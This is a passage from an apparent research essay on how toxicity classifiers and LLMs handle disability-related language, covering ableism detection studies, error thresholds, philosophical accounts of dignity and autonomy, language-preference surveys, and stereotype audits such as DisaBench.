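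The LLMs' ableism ratings were more worrying. In one comment, written mostly in capital letters, the writer explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A platform that used these ratings to remove ableist comments might remove an objection to ableism. Claude and Llama also gave the 25 harmless comments significantly higher ableism ratings overall than disabled people did. Asking an LLM about ableism instead of toxicity can catch more abuse but also produce more false alarms.

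### Can LLMs explain why a comment is ableist?

A platform could use an LLM's explanation to tell a writer why it had hidden their comment. Phutane and colleagues asked another 40 disabled people to assess LLMs' explanations of 25 comments. The participants appreciated that the LLMs recognised common kinds of ableism, but many found the explanations vague, clinical or judgmental.

Claude responded to "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind" with a general reply about misunderstanding disability. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight, which Claude had not mentioned. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought the writer might not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently. Llama, by contrast, was too tentative, and annoyed people by calling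 comments "potentially condescending" when they thought the condescension was obvious.

A later experiment had a result more favourable to AI. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, showed more than 100 disabled people two sets of notes on a short story about a disabled character. GPT-4o had written one set, and the other combined the views of disabled annotators. Participants agreed with both about equally often. Of the participants, 44% preferred the AI's notes, 23% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

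The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Smith and colleagues initially told participants that both sets of notes came from AI, and they had used GPT-4o to draft summaries of the human notes, which they then edited. GPT-4o also had a whole story to work with, while the earlier LLMs had a single comment. Its notes were neat and cautious, which suits an editor checking a draft, but someone who has just received an insult may want an explanation that acknowledges the harm more plainly.

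Smith and colleagues also found that disabled people often disagreed about what was ableist. In one story, a blind character makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment", and a third of participants found this ableist. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the disability in the story. A classifier trained on the majority's view would therefore often misjudge what a particular disabled reader finds ableist.

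### What abuse does when it stays up

In *Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified* (2024), Heung, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 50 disabled people who make videos, posts or live streams, and interviewed 20 of them. Forty-eight of the 50 had experienced hate or harassment because of their disability. The researchers recruited people who had made their disability public, so this figure isn't an estimate for all disabled users.

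Some of the abuse would be hard for a toxicity classifier to detect. A woman who posted a video of her service dog received the comment "there is a market for razors and ropes", which she took as a suggestion to hurt herself. Another creator reported the comment "Life is not worth living if you can't walk" to the platform, which she said found no violation of its guidelines. *Disability Across Cultures* later used that comment in its survey.

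Many creators responded by making themselves less visible. One man no longer wanted to stream video games after strangers mocked his disability and appearance. A woman decided never to post a photo of herself in a wheelchair, and another stopped writing about her condition and posted only about her dog. An autistic creator turned down sponsorships worth thousands of dollars because harassers said she was faking autism for money. Missed abuse, like over-flagging, can therefore lead people to say less about disability.

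An earlier study by Heung and others had similar results with more ordinary insults. *Beyond Harassment* (2026) reports that the study's 20 disabled participants described 12 types of subtle ableism on social media, and that some said they had lost self-confidence. Henderson (2022) reported in *People with disabilities strongly affected by online microaggressions* that many took breaks from social media or shared less about themselves. The abuse may also affect people who only see it. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of Americans said they had held back from posting something after witnessing harassment.

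These interviews give good reason to believe that abuse silences some people, but they can't show how many. Like the TikTok studies, they missed people who had left for good and who may have suffered worse abuse. They also can't separate the effect of the insult from the effect of the platform's failure to remove it, though some people described that failure as a harm in itself. One woman reported a comment accusing her of faking her disability, and she became more worried about posting after Instagram replied that the comment didn't breach its policy.

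Better classifiers would solve only part of this problem. Tech Policy Press argues that platforms often fail to remove ableism because they don't recognise it as hate speech. If the rules allow a comment, it will stay up even if a classifier detects it. One creator said platforms recognised only one disability slur, the "r-word", and had rejected her report of "cripple". Some harassers also used private messages, which a classifier for public comments wouldn't check.

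### Personal filters and who does the work

A platform that won't remove a comment can still let users hide it from their own view. For *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, Heung's team interviewed 23 disabled social media users and showed them designs for AI filters in focus groups. The designs varied in what a filter would catch and in what the user would see instead of the comment.

Most participants wanted to filter ableism by type, such as accusations of faking or sexual comments, rather than by severity. One participant compared calling something "mildly ableist" to asking whether someone had only mildly punched you. Another found patronising remarks more draining than open hate, because he could block a hateful stranger but felt he had to educate a patronising one. A slider set to hide only the most severe ableism would have left him with the comments he most wanted to avoid.

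Participants also favoured content warnings, which let them decide whether to read a comment. Some wanted the warning to name the type of ableism, while others thought even that could upset them on a bad day. Most disliked a design in which AI rewrote the insult more gently. They found it dishonest and patronising, and pointed out that everyone else would still see the original.

Hiding abuse completely can be dangerous if it includes a threat. Some participants wanted to know about death threats so they could tell the police, and creators wanted to know if someone was spreading rumours about them to their followers.

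Many participants did not trust AI to recognise ableism and worried about missing friends' posts, which can be particularly valuable to people who know nobody else with their disability. They asked for a way to exempt trusted accounts and undo mistakes. They saw only pictures of possible filters, so the study doesn't establish whether people would use a working filter or how often it would be wrong.

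Existing filters already take a lot of work. One creator said she constantly added new variations of ableist phrases to her list of blocked words. Another blocked "herbal" to stop strangers from advertising cures, then worried about missing real comments about herbal tea. Creators in the 2024 study also deleted abuse by hand, asked friends to read comments for them, and gathered allies to report the same comment in the hope that the platform would act. Heung and colleagues call this work "invisible labor".

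A personal filter leaves the person under attack to screen out the abuse, while the harasser faces no penalty and other disabled readers still see the comment. When a platform removes the comment, it protects everyone, but a mistaken removal also affects everyone. A personal filter's mistake hides a post from only one person, who can turn the filter off. People can therefore reasonably choose stricter filters for themselves than a platform should impose on all its users, as long as the platform doesn't use those filters as an excuse to ignore reports.

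### Can one threshold reduce both errors?

Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once. At a threshold t, the two error rates are:

missed-abuse rate = P(score < t, among abusive comments)

over-flagging rate = P(score ≥ t, among harmless comments)

If the threshold t is raised, the classifier misses the same amount of abuse or more, and wrongly flags the same amount of harmless text or less. Lowering t does the opposite. If a self-description scores 0.6 and a patronising remark scores 0.3, every threshold that flags the remark also flags the self-description. To flag only the remark, the classifier must score it higher than the self-description.

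The average toxicity scores that Phutane and colleagues reported give a rough idea of how much this matters. The table below assumes that each system's scores follow a bell curve with the reported average and spread. The real scores didn't fit a bell curve exactly, so the percentages are approximate.

| System | Threshold (out of 10) | Ableist comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
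| Perspective | 4 | 63% | 2% |
| Perspective | 3 | 43% | 15% |
| Perspective | 2 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 22% | 3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 9% | 17% |

Suppose a disabled creator receives 1,000 comments, of which 50 are ableist. With a threshold of 2, Perspective would catch about 38 of the 50, but it would also flag more than 400 harmless comments. GPT-4 with a threshold of 5 would catch about 39 and flag about 28 harmless ones. It does better because its scores for the two kinds of comment overlap less, although it also had the advantage of being told that a disabled person was reading the comments. Not all LLMs do this well. Two of the small LLMs in Hu's comparison made few errors of one kind but many of the other.

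A platform can reduce the harm from errors by using different thresholds for different actions. It might require a fairly low ableism score to put a warning on a comment and a very high one to remove the comment. A reader could click through a mistaken warning in a second, though a disabled writer might still resent one on their own post.

To make fewer errors of both kinds, a classifier must better distinguish abuse from other talk about disability, which often requires more than the comment itself. Platforms usually have the post that a comment replies to and could give it to the model. That would help with the accusation of faking under a post about chronic pain, but less when friends use "cripple" with each other and the conversation doesn't show that they are friends.

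## How can a classifier affect autonomy and dignity?

A classifier can affect a disabled person's autonomy if its scores make it harder for her to describe herself as she wants, or to decide for herself whether to mention her disability. Whether it also harms her dignity depends on what dignity is, which philosophers disagree about. Their disagreement matters most when the visible harm is small, for instance when a site flags a harmless sentence but still lets her post it.

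Suppose a woman joins a gardening forum and types "I am a deaf person." The site tells her that her comment may be toxic and asks her to reconsider it. Perspective gave this sentence a toxicity score of 0.44, so only a site with a fairly low threshold would have flagged it. In 2020, Hutchinson and colleagues warned that such prompts could "invalidate language choices" of people writing about disabilities and cause disrespect and offense. They didn't explain what would be wrong with the prompt, or whether it would still be wrong if the woman ignored it.

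### Control over self-description

Autonomy is control over one's own choices. For this writer, it includes choosing what to call herself and whether to tell the forum that she is deaf. The prompt leaves both choices to her, but it makes disclosure slightly harder, because she has to deal with a warning only if she mentions her deafness.

In *Faces of Inequality*, a book on the philosophy of discrimination, Moreau explains why such a burden can matter. She describes a "deliberative freedom" to make decisions about one's life without having to treat certain personal traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as burdens, or having to keep those traits constantly in mind.

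One of Moreau's examples is a Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for two men, Craig and Mullins. Another shop then gave them a cake for free, but they didn't think this undid what had happened. Moreau argues that the refusal had forced them to think about their sexuality, and about other people's views of it, while planning a wedding. The US Supreme Court later reversed a ruling against the baker, but Moreau's argument is about the moral complaint.

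The deaf woman came to talk about gardening and now has to think about how strangers react to deafness. Her case is milder than the couple's, because the baker refused to serve them and the site only asks her a question. Moreau also thinks people have a right to this freedom only in some circumstances, and that other people's interests count. Other forum members' interest in not being insulted can justify questioning an abusive comment, but they gain nothing when the site questions how someone describes themselves.

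A correct prompt can support autonomy. Someone typing in anger may be glad of a chance to think again, and may learn how readers are likely to take the comment. But the deaf woman gets false information. If she believes that the word "deaf" offends people, she may drop it.

Classifiers can also push people to disclose more than they want to. Moreau describes restaurants that stock only tight or buttoned uniforms, so a new employee with a muscular disability has to ask for a different one and present themselves as "abnormal". If a classifier removes a man's joke about being a "crip", he may have to tell a moderator that he is disabled to get it back, even if he had meant only his friends to know.

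### Three accounts of dignity

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) starts from the old link between dignity and rank, when a king had a different dignity from a bishop. In his view, the modern idea of dignity still involves rank but gives every human being the same high rank. On this account, the site doesn't give a deaf person's words the same standing as anyone else's, because a man who wrote "I am a tall person" would see no warning. This is true regardless of how the woman feels about the prompt.

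But unequal treatment doesn't always lower someone's status. A spellchecker that underlines unusual surnames annoys some people more than others, but few of them would say it denies them equal status. The toxicity prompt more plausibly does, because it implies that the writer has behaved badly.

Avishai Margalit (1996) defines a decent society as one whose institutions don't humiliate people. An institution humiliates someone if it gives her a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. This is different from making her feel humiliated, since she could feel that way without a good reason, or have a good reason and not care. If the deaf woman has grounds to think that the prompt reflects the site's opinion of deaf people, she has a sound reason. If she knows that the prompt results from a statistical error, her reason is weaker, though she may still resent a company that knows about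 the error and doesn't fix it.

Margalit added in a postscript, *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), that how humiliating an act of inequality or coercion is depends partly on what it communicates and symbolizes. So the wording of the prompt matters. A message that the software couldn't interpret her sentence would interrupt her just as much as the word "toxic", but would give her much less reason to feel insulted.

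In *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues that it is wrong to distinguish between people by their traits if doing so demeans any of them. She discusses a law that makes Black passengers sit at the back of the bus. In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), she states two conditions for wrongful discrimination: the action expresses denigration, and whoever performs it has power over the person affected. She prefers this to an account based on humiliation because segregation also wronged people who defied it and weren't humiliated by it.

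The forum meets the condition about power because it controls what appears there. It is harder to decide whether the prompt expresses denigration, which for Hellman depends on context and convention. In everyday use, calling a remark toxic means that decent people shouldn't make it, so applying the word to "I am a deaf person" suggests that deafness is shameful to mention. That is a reasonable interpretation, but someone used to unreliable filters might see only a software error.

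### If she posts it anyway, or never finds out

Suppose the woman ignores the prompt and her sentence appears unchanged. She has lost a few seconds but has still said what she wanted to say. Hellman's point about people who defied segregation suggests that ignoring an insult doesn't cancel it. But those people risked punishment, and the woman risks nothing by clicking a button, so if the site has wronged her, the wrong is far smaller than the one done to them.

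Usually only the writer sees such a prompt, so it can't directly lower her standing with other members. Moreau similarly argues that the bakery's policy on wedding cakes probably did little by itself to lower the social position of gay couples, which is partly why she explains the wrong in terms of freedom. But a message can be insulting even if nobody else sees it, as when a manager belittles an employee behind a closed door. Privacy also makes the bias harder to detect, because the woman can't see whether hearing people get the same prompt when they introduce themselves.

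The accounts differ most if she never learns of the score. If the site only stores it, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged her. *No Harm, Still Foul*, a philosophical paper on slurs, argues that using a slur is objectionable even if it affects nobody, such as when the speaker is alone, because expressing a morally defective attitude is objectionable in itself. But that argument doesn't apply to a stored score, which doesn't express anyone's attitude.

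If the site secretly uses the score to show her comment to fewer people, it denies her equal standing, so Waldron's account applies easily. It also reduces her autonomy, since she can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about or move to another forum because of it. Accounts based on humiliation or denigration fit less well because she receives no message. Hellman recognizes a related difficulty and sketches a change to her theory for laws and policies that lack a clear symbolic meaning. The difficulty matters because, if dignity were only about messages, TikTok's hidden limits on disabled users would have raised no question of dignity until someone revealed them.

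### Who decides which words are respectful?

Some prompts would warn writers about their choice of words for a disability, and there is a good case for some of these. The phrases that Hutchinson and colleagues classed as non-recommended include "a mongoloid" and "a deaf and dumb person". A hearing writer might use the second out of ignorance, and a prompt could spare deaf readers the insult and the writer some embarrassment. Psychologists quoted by the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, a disability research centre, want their colleagues to speak out against offensive language. They also object to euphemisms for disability and want psychologists to honour patients' own preferences.

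Language guidelines can advise people both to avoid certain words and to respect individual preferences because they mostly cover how to describe others. The IRIS Center's *Language Preferences*, a teaching page, calls "crippled" unacceptable but also tells readers to respect individual preferences. A teacher can follow both rules by avoiding the word but accepting it from a student who uses it for himself. A classifier that processes only the text can't distinguish the teacher's use of the word from the student's, so when it enforces the rule against the word, it also restricts how disabled people describe themselves.

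Disabled people don't agree on a single wording that a site could recommend to everyone. Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022) surveyed 519 disabled people for *Should I Say “Disabled People” or “People with Disabilities”?* and analysed the answers of 491 from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

| Type of disability | People | Prefer identity-first | Prefer person-first | No preference |
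|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 112 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Learning | 36 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Hearing | 50 | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Mental health | 122 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Chronic illness | 149 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Neurological | 53 | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| Vision | 248 | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Mobility | 104 | 39% | 46% | 14% |

In the paper's main result, 49% of disabled people preferred identity-first language, 33% preferred person-first, and 18% had no preference. But these percentages come from 895 observations, so they appear to include some people more than once. The paper's figures by country, which include each person once, are 42% identity-first, 38% person-first and 20% no preference, so the split between the two styles is much closer to even. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and disability organisations, so people who care about the debate may be overrepresented.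 Among the American respondents, differences in preference between types of disability weren't statistically significant.

Preferences also differed by age. Of the respondents aged 18 to 25, 61% preferred identity-first language, compared with 17% of those over 70, although the older group had only 18 people. A site that made the younger group's preference its standard would correct many older people's descriptions of themselves.

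Sharif and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys with conflicting results. In one, 63 disabled people rated "disabled people" the most respectful term and "differently-abled" the most disrespectful. In the other, disabled students were uncomfortable with being called "disabled". Following their guidelines, Hutchinson and colleagues classed both "a disabled person" and "a differently abled person" as non-recommended. A model trained to follow that list would penalise both the term the first group rated most respectful and the one they rated most disrespectful.

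Autistic people agree more about language, but not completely. Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Autism related language preferences of English speaking individuals across the globe*, found that people in different countries preferred similar terms, including "autistic person", but found no way to talk about autism that everyone accepted. According to The Society Pages, between 75% and 90% of the 654 people surveyed, depending on the country, preferred identity-first language. About two thirds or more also accepted "autistic" as a noun, as in "an autistic", which others found dehumanizing.

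The reasons people gave Sharif and colleagues show why a correction could hurt. One blind respondent said that person-first language treats disability as "something to be ashamed of". If a site told him to write "a person with blindness", he would probably take it to mean that his blindness is shameful, which the guideline was meant to avoid. A woman with a mobility disability preferred person-first language because being disabled wasn't among the most interesting things about her. Another blind respondent didn't care about the order of the words, so a prompt would only waste his time.

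Letting people record a preference in their profiles wouldn't fully solve the problem. One respondent wrote "blind person" among friends and "person with a disability" at work. Another preferred identity-first language for her autism and person-first language for her anxiety. In a survey by Fable, an accessibility company, 39% of disabled people said their preference between the two forms changes with the situation.

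A term can also be acceptable in one language and offensive in another. *DisaBench*, a set of tests of how LLMs treat disability, notes that French officials use the equivalent of "handicapped", which is offensive in English. A site that translated its English list into French would therefore correct writers for using an official term.

### Can software without attitudes demean anyone?

A classifier calculates a number from patterns in old comments. It feels no contempt for deaf people, and the people at the company may never have thought about deafness. So if demeaning someone means expressing contempt, it seems that nobody has demeaned the woman on the forum. *No Harm, Still Foul* gives this objection some support, because its account of why slurs are wrong depends on the attitude the speaker expresses.

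But the company chose to use the classifier, decided to question comments, set the threshold and wrote the message that includes the word "toxic". It is responsible for what it shows users, as a newspaper is responsible for an insulting headline that a program produced. How much blame it deserves depends on what it knew. A company that had no reason to suspect the error has made a mistake, but if it has received complaints from deaf users for a year and done nothing, it has taken the attitude that their trouble doesn't matter much.

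An action can also have a public meaning that nobody intended. Suppose a town hall has a sign sending wheelchair users to a back door beside the rubbish bins. The architect may only have wanted a short ramp, but visitors can still reasonably take the arrangement to mean that some citizens are an afterthought. Hellman's account allows for this because it bases an action's meaning on context and convention.

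This reply depends on how people understand the prompts. If users see them as random errors, like a spellchecker's false alarms, they will take a prompt more as a sign of the software's quality than as a comment on deaf people. The argument is stronger if people notice that the errors keep affecting the same groups.

Moreau offers a way to criticise the prompt without relying on its message. She thinks Hellman puts too much weight on what discrimination expresses. A dress code that requires waitresses to wear heels also makes it harder for them to move and gives them less say over their appearance, whatever it expresses about women. Moreau uses the term "structural accommodations" for policies and physical arrangements that quietly suit a more privileged group and make its needs seem normal. A classifier trained on comments that mostly discuss disability as a problem could be a structural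 accommodation, because it works well for people who never mention a disability and makes those who do look like exceptions.

In 2019, Hutchinson and colleagues endorsed the view that failing to take account of disabled people in design may be a fundamentally different wrong from treating them as inferior. A biased classifier usually begins with a design failure, but it can look like contempt to the woman reading the prompt, who has no way to check which it is.

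### Is dignity too vague to guide design?

An engineer might accept these arguments and still not know what to build, because philosophers have variously identified dignity with equal rank, moral inviolability, basic capabilities and even self-control. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, argues that four difficulties blur Margalit's concept of humiliation. A review of *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the book version of Waldron's lectures, recommends the book but rejects much of his case against rival theories.

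People with relevant experience disagree about particular cases too. For *DisaBench*, four annotators with disabilities judged whether LLMs' answers were harmful, with two judging each answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.09 for answers involving pity and 0.18 for answers that ignored a relevant disability. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. A rule against "undignified" output would therefore be hard to apply consistently, especially to pity.

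These disagreements are a good reason not to build a dignity score. They matter less for the choices in the deaf woman's case, because designers can ask more specific questions, such as whether "deaf" triggers the prompt more often than "tall", whether the message accuses the writer of something, and whether she can keep her own words without explaining herself to a moderator. Waldron, Margalit and Hellman would give different reasons for caring about the answers, but under all three accounts, the prompt should be accurate and shouldn't accuse innocent people. Their disagreement about hidden scores is less of a problem in practice, since a hidden penalty for mentioning deafness is unfair whether or not it violates dignity.

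### Does one needless click matter?

A woman who sees only one mistaken warning in her life experiences an annoyance and perhaps a small insult, but not an attack on her dignity. People put up with worse interruptions every day, including cookie notices and forgotten passwords. If every mistaken prompt counted as an attack on dignity, the term would be less useful for describing serious cases, such as an institution that locks disabled people away.

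Repeated prompts are harder to dismiss. Suppose a site questions 5% of harmless comments that mention a disability, but would question only 2% of the same comments without the mention. A woman who posts ten such comments a week would get about 26 prompts a year instead of 10. The extra 16 would all be about her disability, and other sites might use the same classifier. This is closer to Moreau's description of a person having to keep a trait constantly in mind. If the gap were a tenth as large, she would get only one or two extra prompts a year, and the argument that the prompts' effects add up would be weak.

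Knowing that the software is unreliable may not fully protect people either. For *DisaBench*, Microsoft researchers held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and worked with disabled contributors to define categories of harm. The contributors could recognise and dismiss some bad answers from AI systems, but reported that pity and unsolicited health advice hurt even when they already knew not to trust the system. They also counted being told to mask a disability as a harm to identity. Their experience was with LLMs' answers, which are longer and more personal than a one-line warning, so it only suggests how people might react to such a warning.

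### What studies can test

Researchers can test several of these claims by asking deaf volunteers to introduce themselves on a trial forum and randomly showing each person a toxicity warning, a message that the software couldn't interpret the sentence, or no message. They could then compare how many people removed the word "deaf", how many gave up on posting, and how they interpreted the messages. Showing the same messages to hearing people would help show how the public understands them. Repeating the test over several months would show whether people get used to the warnings or mind them more.

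Interviews suggest that disabled people care who controls the words used about them. A blind TikTok user avoided certain words because of the platform's flags, and most participants in a study of AI filters disliked the idea of software softening other people's insults. But neither finding is about being prompted to reword one's own comment.

No experiment can settle whether a site wrongs someone who feels no hurt or never finds out. If every deaf volunteer laughed at the warning, that would be good evidence that it does little psychological harm, but someone who shares Waldron's view could still object that hearing people don't have to laugh off such a warning.

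## Do classifiers reinforce stereotypes about disability?

Classifiers learn stereotypes about disability from their training text, but nobody has shown that using classifiers strengthens those stereotypes in society. Researchers can examine a model's training text and output directly. To show an effect on society, they would have to measure people's beliefs about disabled people and separate the influence of classifiers from that of films, news and everything else people see.

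Hutchinson and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found preferences for non-disabled people, both in what participants said and in their implicit associations. Perspective came out ten years later, so it can't have caused those preferences, but it could help preserve or spread them.

### Mental illness in the Jigsaw comments

A classifier could pick up a stereotype from the comments that Jigsaw released. Of the 4,889 that mention mental illness, annotators labelled 1,030 (21%) as toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. Many of these labels may have been correct, since someone who calls a politician mentally ill is usually being rude. But a classifier's best estimate from the mention of mental illness alone would be a 21% chance that the comment was toxic, even if the commenter was describing their own depression.

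To find out what else people discussed in these comments, Hutchinson and colleagues used a measure called the log-odds ratio. Suppose "homeless" accounts for 20 of every 10,000 words in comments that mention mental illness, and 5 of every 10,000 in other comments. The odds of finding the word are about four times as high in the first group, and the log-odds ratio is the logarithm of this ratio. A word equally common in both groups gets zero, and one more common in the other comments gets a negative number.

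A rare word could reach a ratio of four by luck, so the method also takes account of uncertainty:

score = log-odds ratio ÷ standard error of the log-odds ratio

A score above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The score measures how strong the evidence of a difference is, so a score of 12 doesn't mean a word is 12 times as common.

The team read the 100 highest-scoring words and phrases and sorted most of them into five kinds. The table gives the top two of each kind and the average score of the top ten.

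| Kind of word | Top two, with scores | Average of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Names for the condition | "mentally ill" (23.1), "mental illness" (22.1) | 14.3 |
| Social topics | "homeless" (12.2), "guns" (8.4) | 6.5 |
| Ways of referring to people | "people" (9.0), "person" (7.5) | 6.2 |
| Treatment | "help" (9.7), "treatment" (9.6) | 5.8 |
| Services and buildings | "hospital" (6.3), "services" (5.3) | 4.2 |

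Apart from names for the condition, the social topics, mostly homelessness, guns and drugs, had the highest average score. But "help" and "treatment" each scored higher than "guns", so people also wrote a good deal about care.

Toxic comments alone don't explain the pattern, because the team compared groups that were each half toxic and half non-toxic. But they had only 1,030 toxic comments about mental illness, so they repeated them to get 3,859. Each one counted almost four times on average, which makes the scores look more certain than they are. The repetition also gave toxic comments half the weight in the analysis, though they made up only a fifth of the original comments about mental illness.

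The measure counts words regardless of what people said with them. "Most mentally ill people never touch a gun" adds as much to the association between mental illness and guns as a comment blaming mentally ill people for shootings. A simple classifier that adds up word weights has the same limitation, so it can learn the association even from comments that argue against the stereotype.

### What happens when examples are scarce?

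Annotators checked 405,000 of the Jigsaw comments for mentions of disability, but found fewer than 100 for each type other than mental illness. With so few examples, a classifier can mistake a coincidence for a pattern. One angry thread about disabled parking spaces could lead it to treat the word "wheelchair" as a sign of abuse. Suppose 80 comments mention a physical disability and the true rate of toxicity is 8%. By chance, the rate among those 80 could easily be anywhere from 2% to 14%. Among the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness, chance would usually move the rate by less than one percentage point.

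Newer audits suggest that datasets for detecting hate still rarely cover disability. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets published by March 2022. Race was a named target in 38% of them, gender in 35% and religion in 32%, while disability was rare.

Yet words for disability were fairly common in the hateful posts. Yu and colleagues searched 15 widely used datasets using a list of words for each group, and 9% of the hateful posts matched the disability list, the same share as for race. The disability list consists entirely of insults, including one for liberals that is built from a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, so many of the posts were probably attacks on people who weren't disabled. A classifier trained on such data would associate disability mostly with insults. The search can't show how often the datasets include harmless text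 about disability, because the list contains no ordinary words such as "deaf".

A classifier can detect hate about disability reasonably well even when few of its training examples concern disability. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on 1,000 social media posts, few of which concerned disability. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful posts it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The classifier scored 0.70 for hate about disability, compared with 0.64 for gender, 0.50 for national origin and 0.49 for religion.

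Broad categories such as religion may be harder for classifiers because the insults vary so much. Hate speech about disability may be easier because it often uses a few well-known slurs. Adding about 30,000 slightly altered copies of the original posts raised the disability score to 0.80, while repeating the posts unchanged raised it to 0.73, so the added variety helped.

A recent moderation model shows little sign of being worse at detecting hate against disabled people than hate in general. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 machine-written statements about different groups. The model's F1 score was 85.1% for disability and 85.5% overall. Such a score can't rule out stereotyping, because a model could recognise nearly every slur and still treat "autistic" as an insult or miss a condescending remark, as the small LLMs in the study of anti-autistic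 language did.

### Filling in the blank

A model can learn associations between words before anyone trains it to detect toxicity. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. Developers often build classifiers from BERT, as the makers of Toxic-BERT did, so its associations could carry over to those classifiers.

Hutchinson and colleagues tested BERT with sentences such as "A deaf person is ___". They used the recommended phrases for disabilities, along with variants about relatives and friends, and collected BERT's ten most likely words for each blank. They then put each word into "A person is ___" and scored that sentence with Google's sentiment model. The scored sentence left out the disability phrase, so the phrase couldn't directly affect the sentiment score.

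About 15% of the suggested words produced a negative score for "a person without a disability", and the share was higher for most of the disability phrases. BERT had therefore learned to predict negative words more often after a mention of disability.

The test has two weaknesses. If BERT filled the blank with another word for a disability, such as "blind", the sentiment model could have scored that word as negative. Some negative words may also be accurate. "A person with depression is sad" is less of a stereotype than "A person with depression is dangerous", but the test could count both the same way.

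### From negative to inspirational stereotypes

BERT and the Jigsaw comments are now dated, and newer models can stereotype disabled people in the opposite direction, by making them sound too positive. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) prompted GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts introducing themselves as a disabled person. They compared the 1,080 generated posts with about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as disabled. VADER, the dictionary-based sentiment tool, rated between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the real posts as negative. Another classifier found no signs of depression in any of GPT-4o mini's posts, including those written as someone with depression.

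Bombieri and colleagues also used the log-odds measure and found that "community", "journey" and "inclusion" were among the words most typical of the generated posts, while "job", "pain" and "doctor" were typical of the real ones. The generated posts often described a disabled person who faces a challenge, grows and accepts it. Disabled people have long objected to stories that use their lives mainly to inspire others, because such stories leave out problems like unemployment and inaccessible buildings.

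The set-up partly explains the contrast between the models' posts and those on Reddit. The models had to introduce themselves, which people tend to do cheerfully, while many Reddit users were looking for help, including in a forum about depression. The models also wrote almost entirely positive posts when they played a person with no stated disability.

The difference between the two kinds of generated post is better evidence of a stereotype. Words such as "career", "adventure" and "festival" were more typical of posts that mentioned no disability, while "proud", "struggle" and "inclusive" were more typical of posts written as if by disabled people. The models had learned to associate disability with overcoming hardship, and ordinary life with people without disabilities. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may stereotype less.

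### Stereotypes that toxicity screening lets through

*DisaBench* tests how often LLMs repeat stereotypes and whether moderation classifiers detect them. The Microsoft team gave 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 and collected 525 answers. Some prompts were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Others asked for something harmful, such as reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each answer without knowing which model had written it.

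The two annotators agreed on 382 answers and judged 17.5% of them (about 67) harmful. Stereotyping accounted for 42% of the harmful answers, or about 28. Overt abuse was rare. In one harmful answer, a model responded to a Deaf person's question about careers with a list of jobs that Deaf people can do.

The 42% figure depends on which prompts were used and which answers were counted, so it doesn't measure how much of the harm disabled people experience from LLMs comes from stereotyping. Of the 175 prompts, 32 targeted stereotyping, more than targeted any other harm. The figure also covers only answers on which both annotators agreed. They agreed much less about pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) than about stereotyping, so answers harmful in those two ways were more likely to be left out.

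A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed answers but had no personal experience of disability and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. After these decisions, the share of harmful answers was 23.6%.

The researchers then ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation service and an academic hate-speech classifier. These flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful answers, at most two or three each, and caught nothing outside the stereotyping category. Their developers built them to detect abuse, so they weren't necessarily failing at their intended task. But a company that relied on them to screen an LLM's answers would let nearly all of these stereotypes reach users.

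*DisaBench* tests text that LLMs generated, so it shows what toxicity screening can miss, but not that a classifier caused the stereotypes or that any reader came to believe them.

### Could skewed sentiment scores change opinions?

A biased sentiment model could affect beliefs about disability if people use its scores to measure public opinion. A charity using the model might report that posts about wheelchair users are unusually negative, and a newspaper might repeat the finding. Readers could conclude that most people dislike or pity wheelchair users, and treat that attitude as normal. An advertiser that saw the same figures might leave disabled people out of its campaigns.

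The drop in score that starts this chain is well documented for some tools and some disabilities. The later steps are plausible, but no study seems to have measured how a real organisation's sentiment report affects its readers.

Bombieri and colleagues' analysis of Reddit posts shows how hard such scores can be to interpret. They used VADER, which penalised clinical terms in the BITS tests, so some of the 53% of real posts that it rated negative may have mentioned a diagnosis but expressed little unhappiness. But VADER rated the generated posts positive even though they discussed the same disabilities, so mentioning a disability can't explain the whole difference. Many of the real posts did describe pain, debt or despair.

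A post can get a negative score because it describes a real problem, such as a landlord who refuses to install a ramp, or only because it includes a word for a condition that the classifier treats as negative. Dismissing every negative score as bias would mean missing the real problems, but accepting every score could present disabled people's lives as sadder than they are. Reading a sample of the posts would help an analyst tell which scores reflect real complaints.

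### Fewer posts and less familiarity

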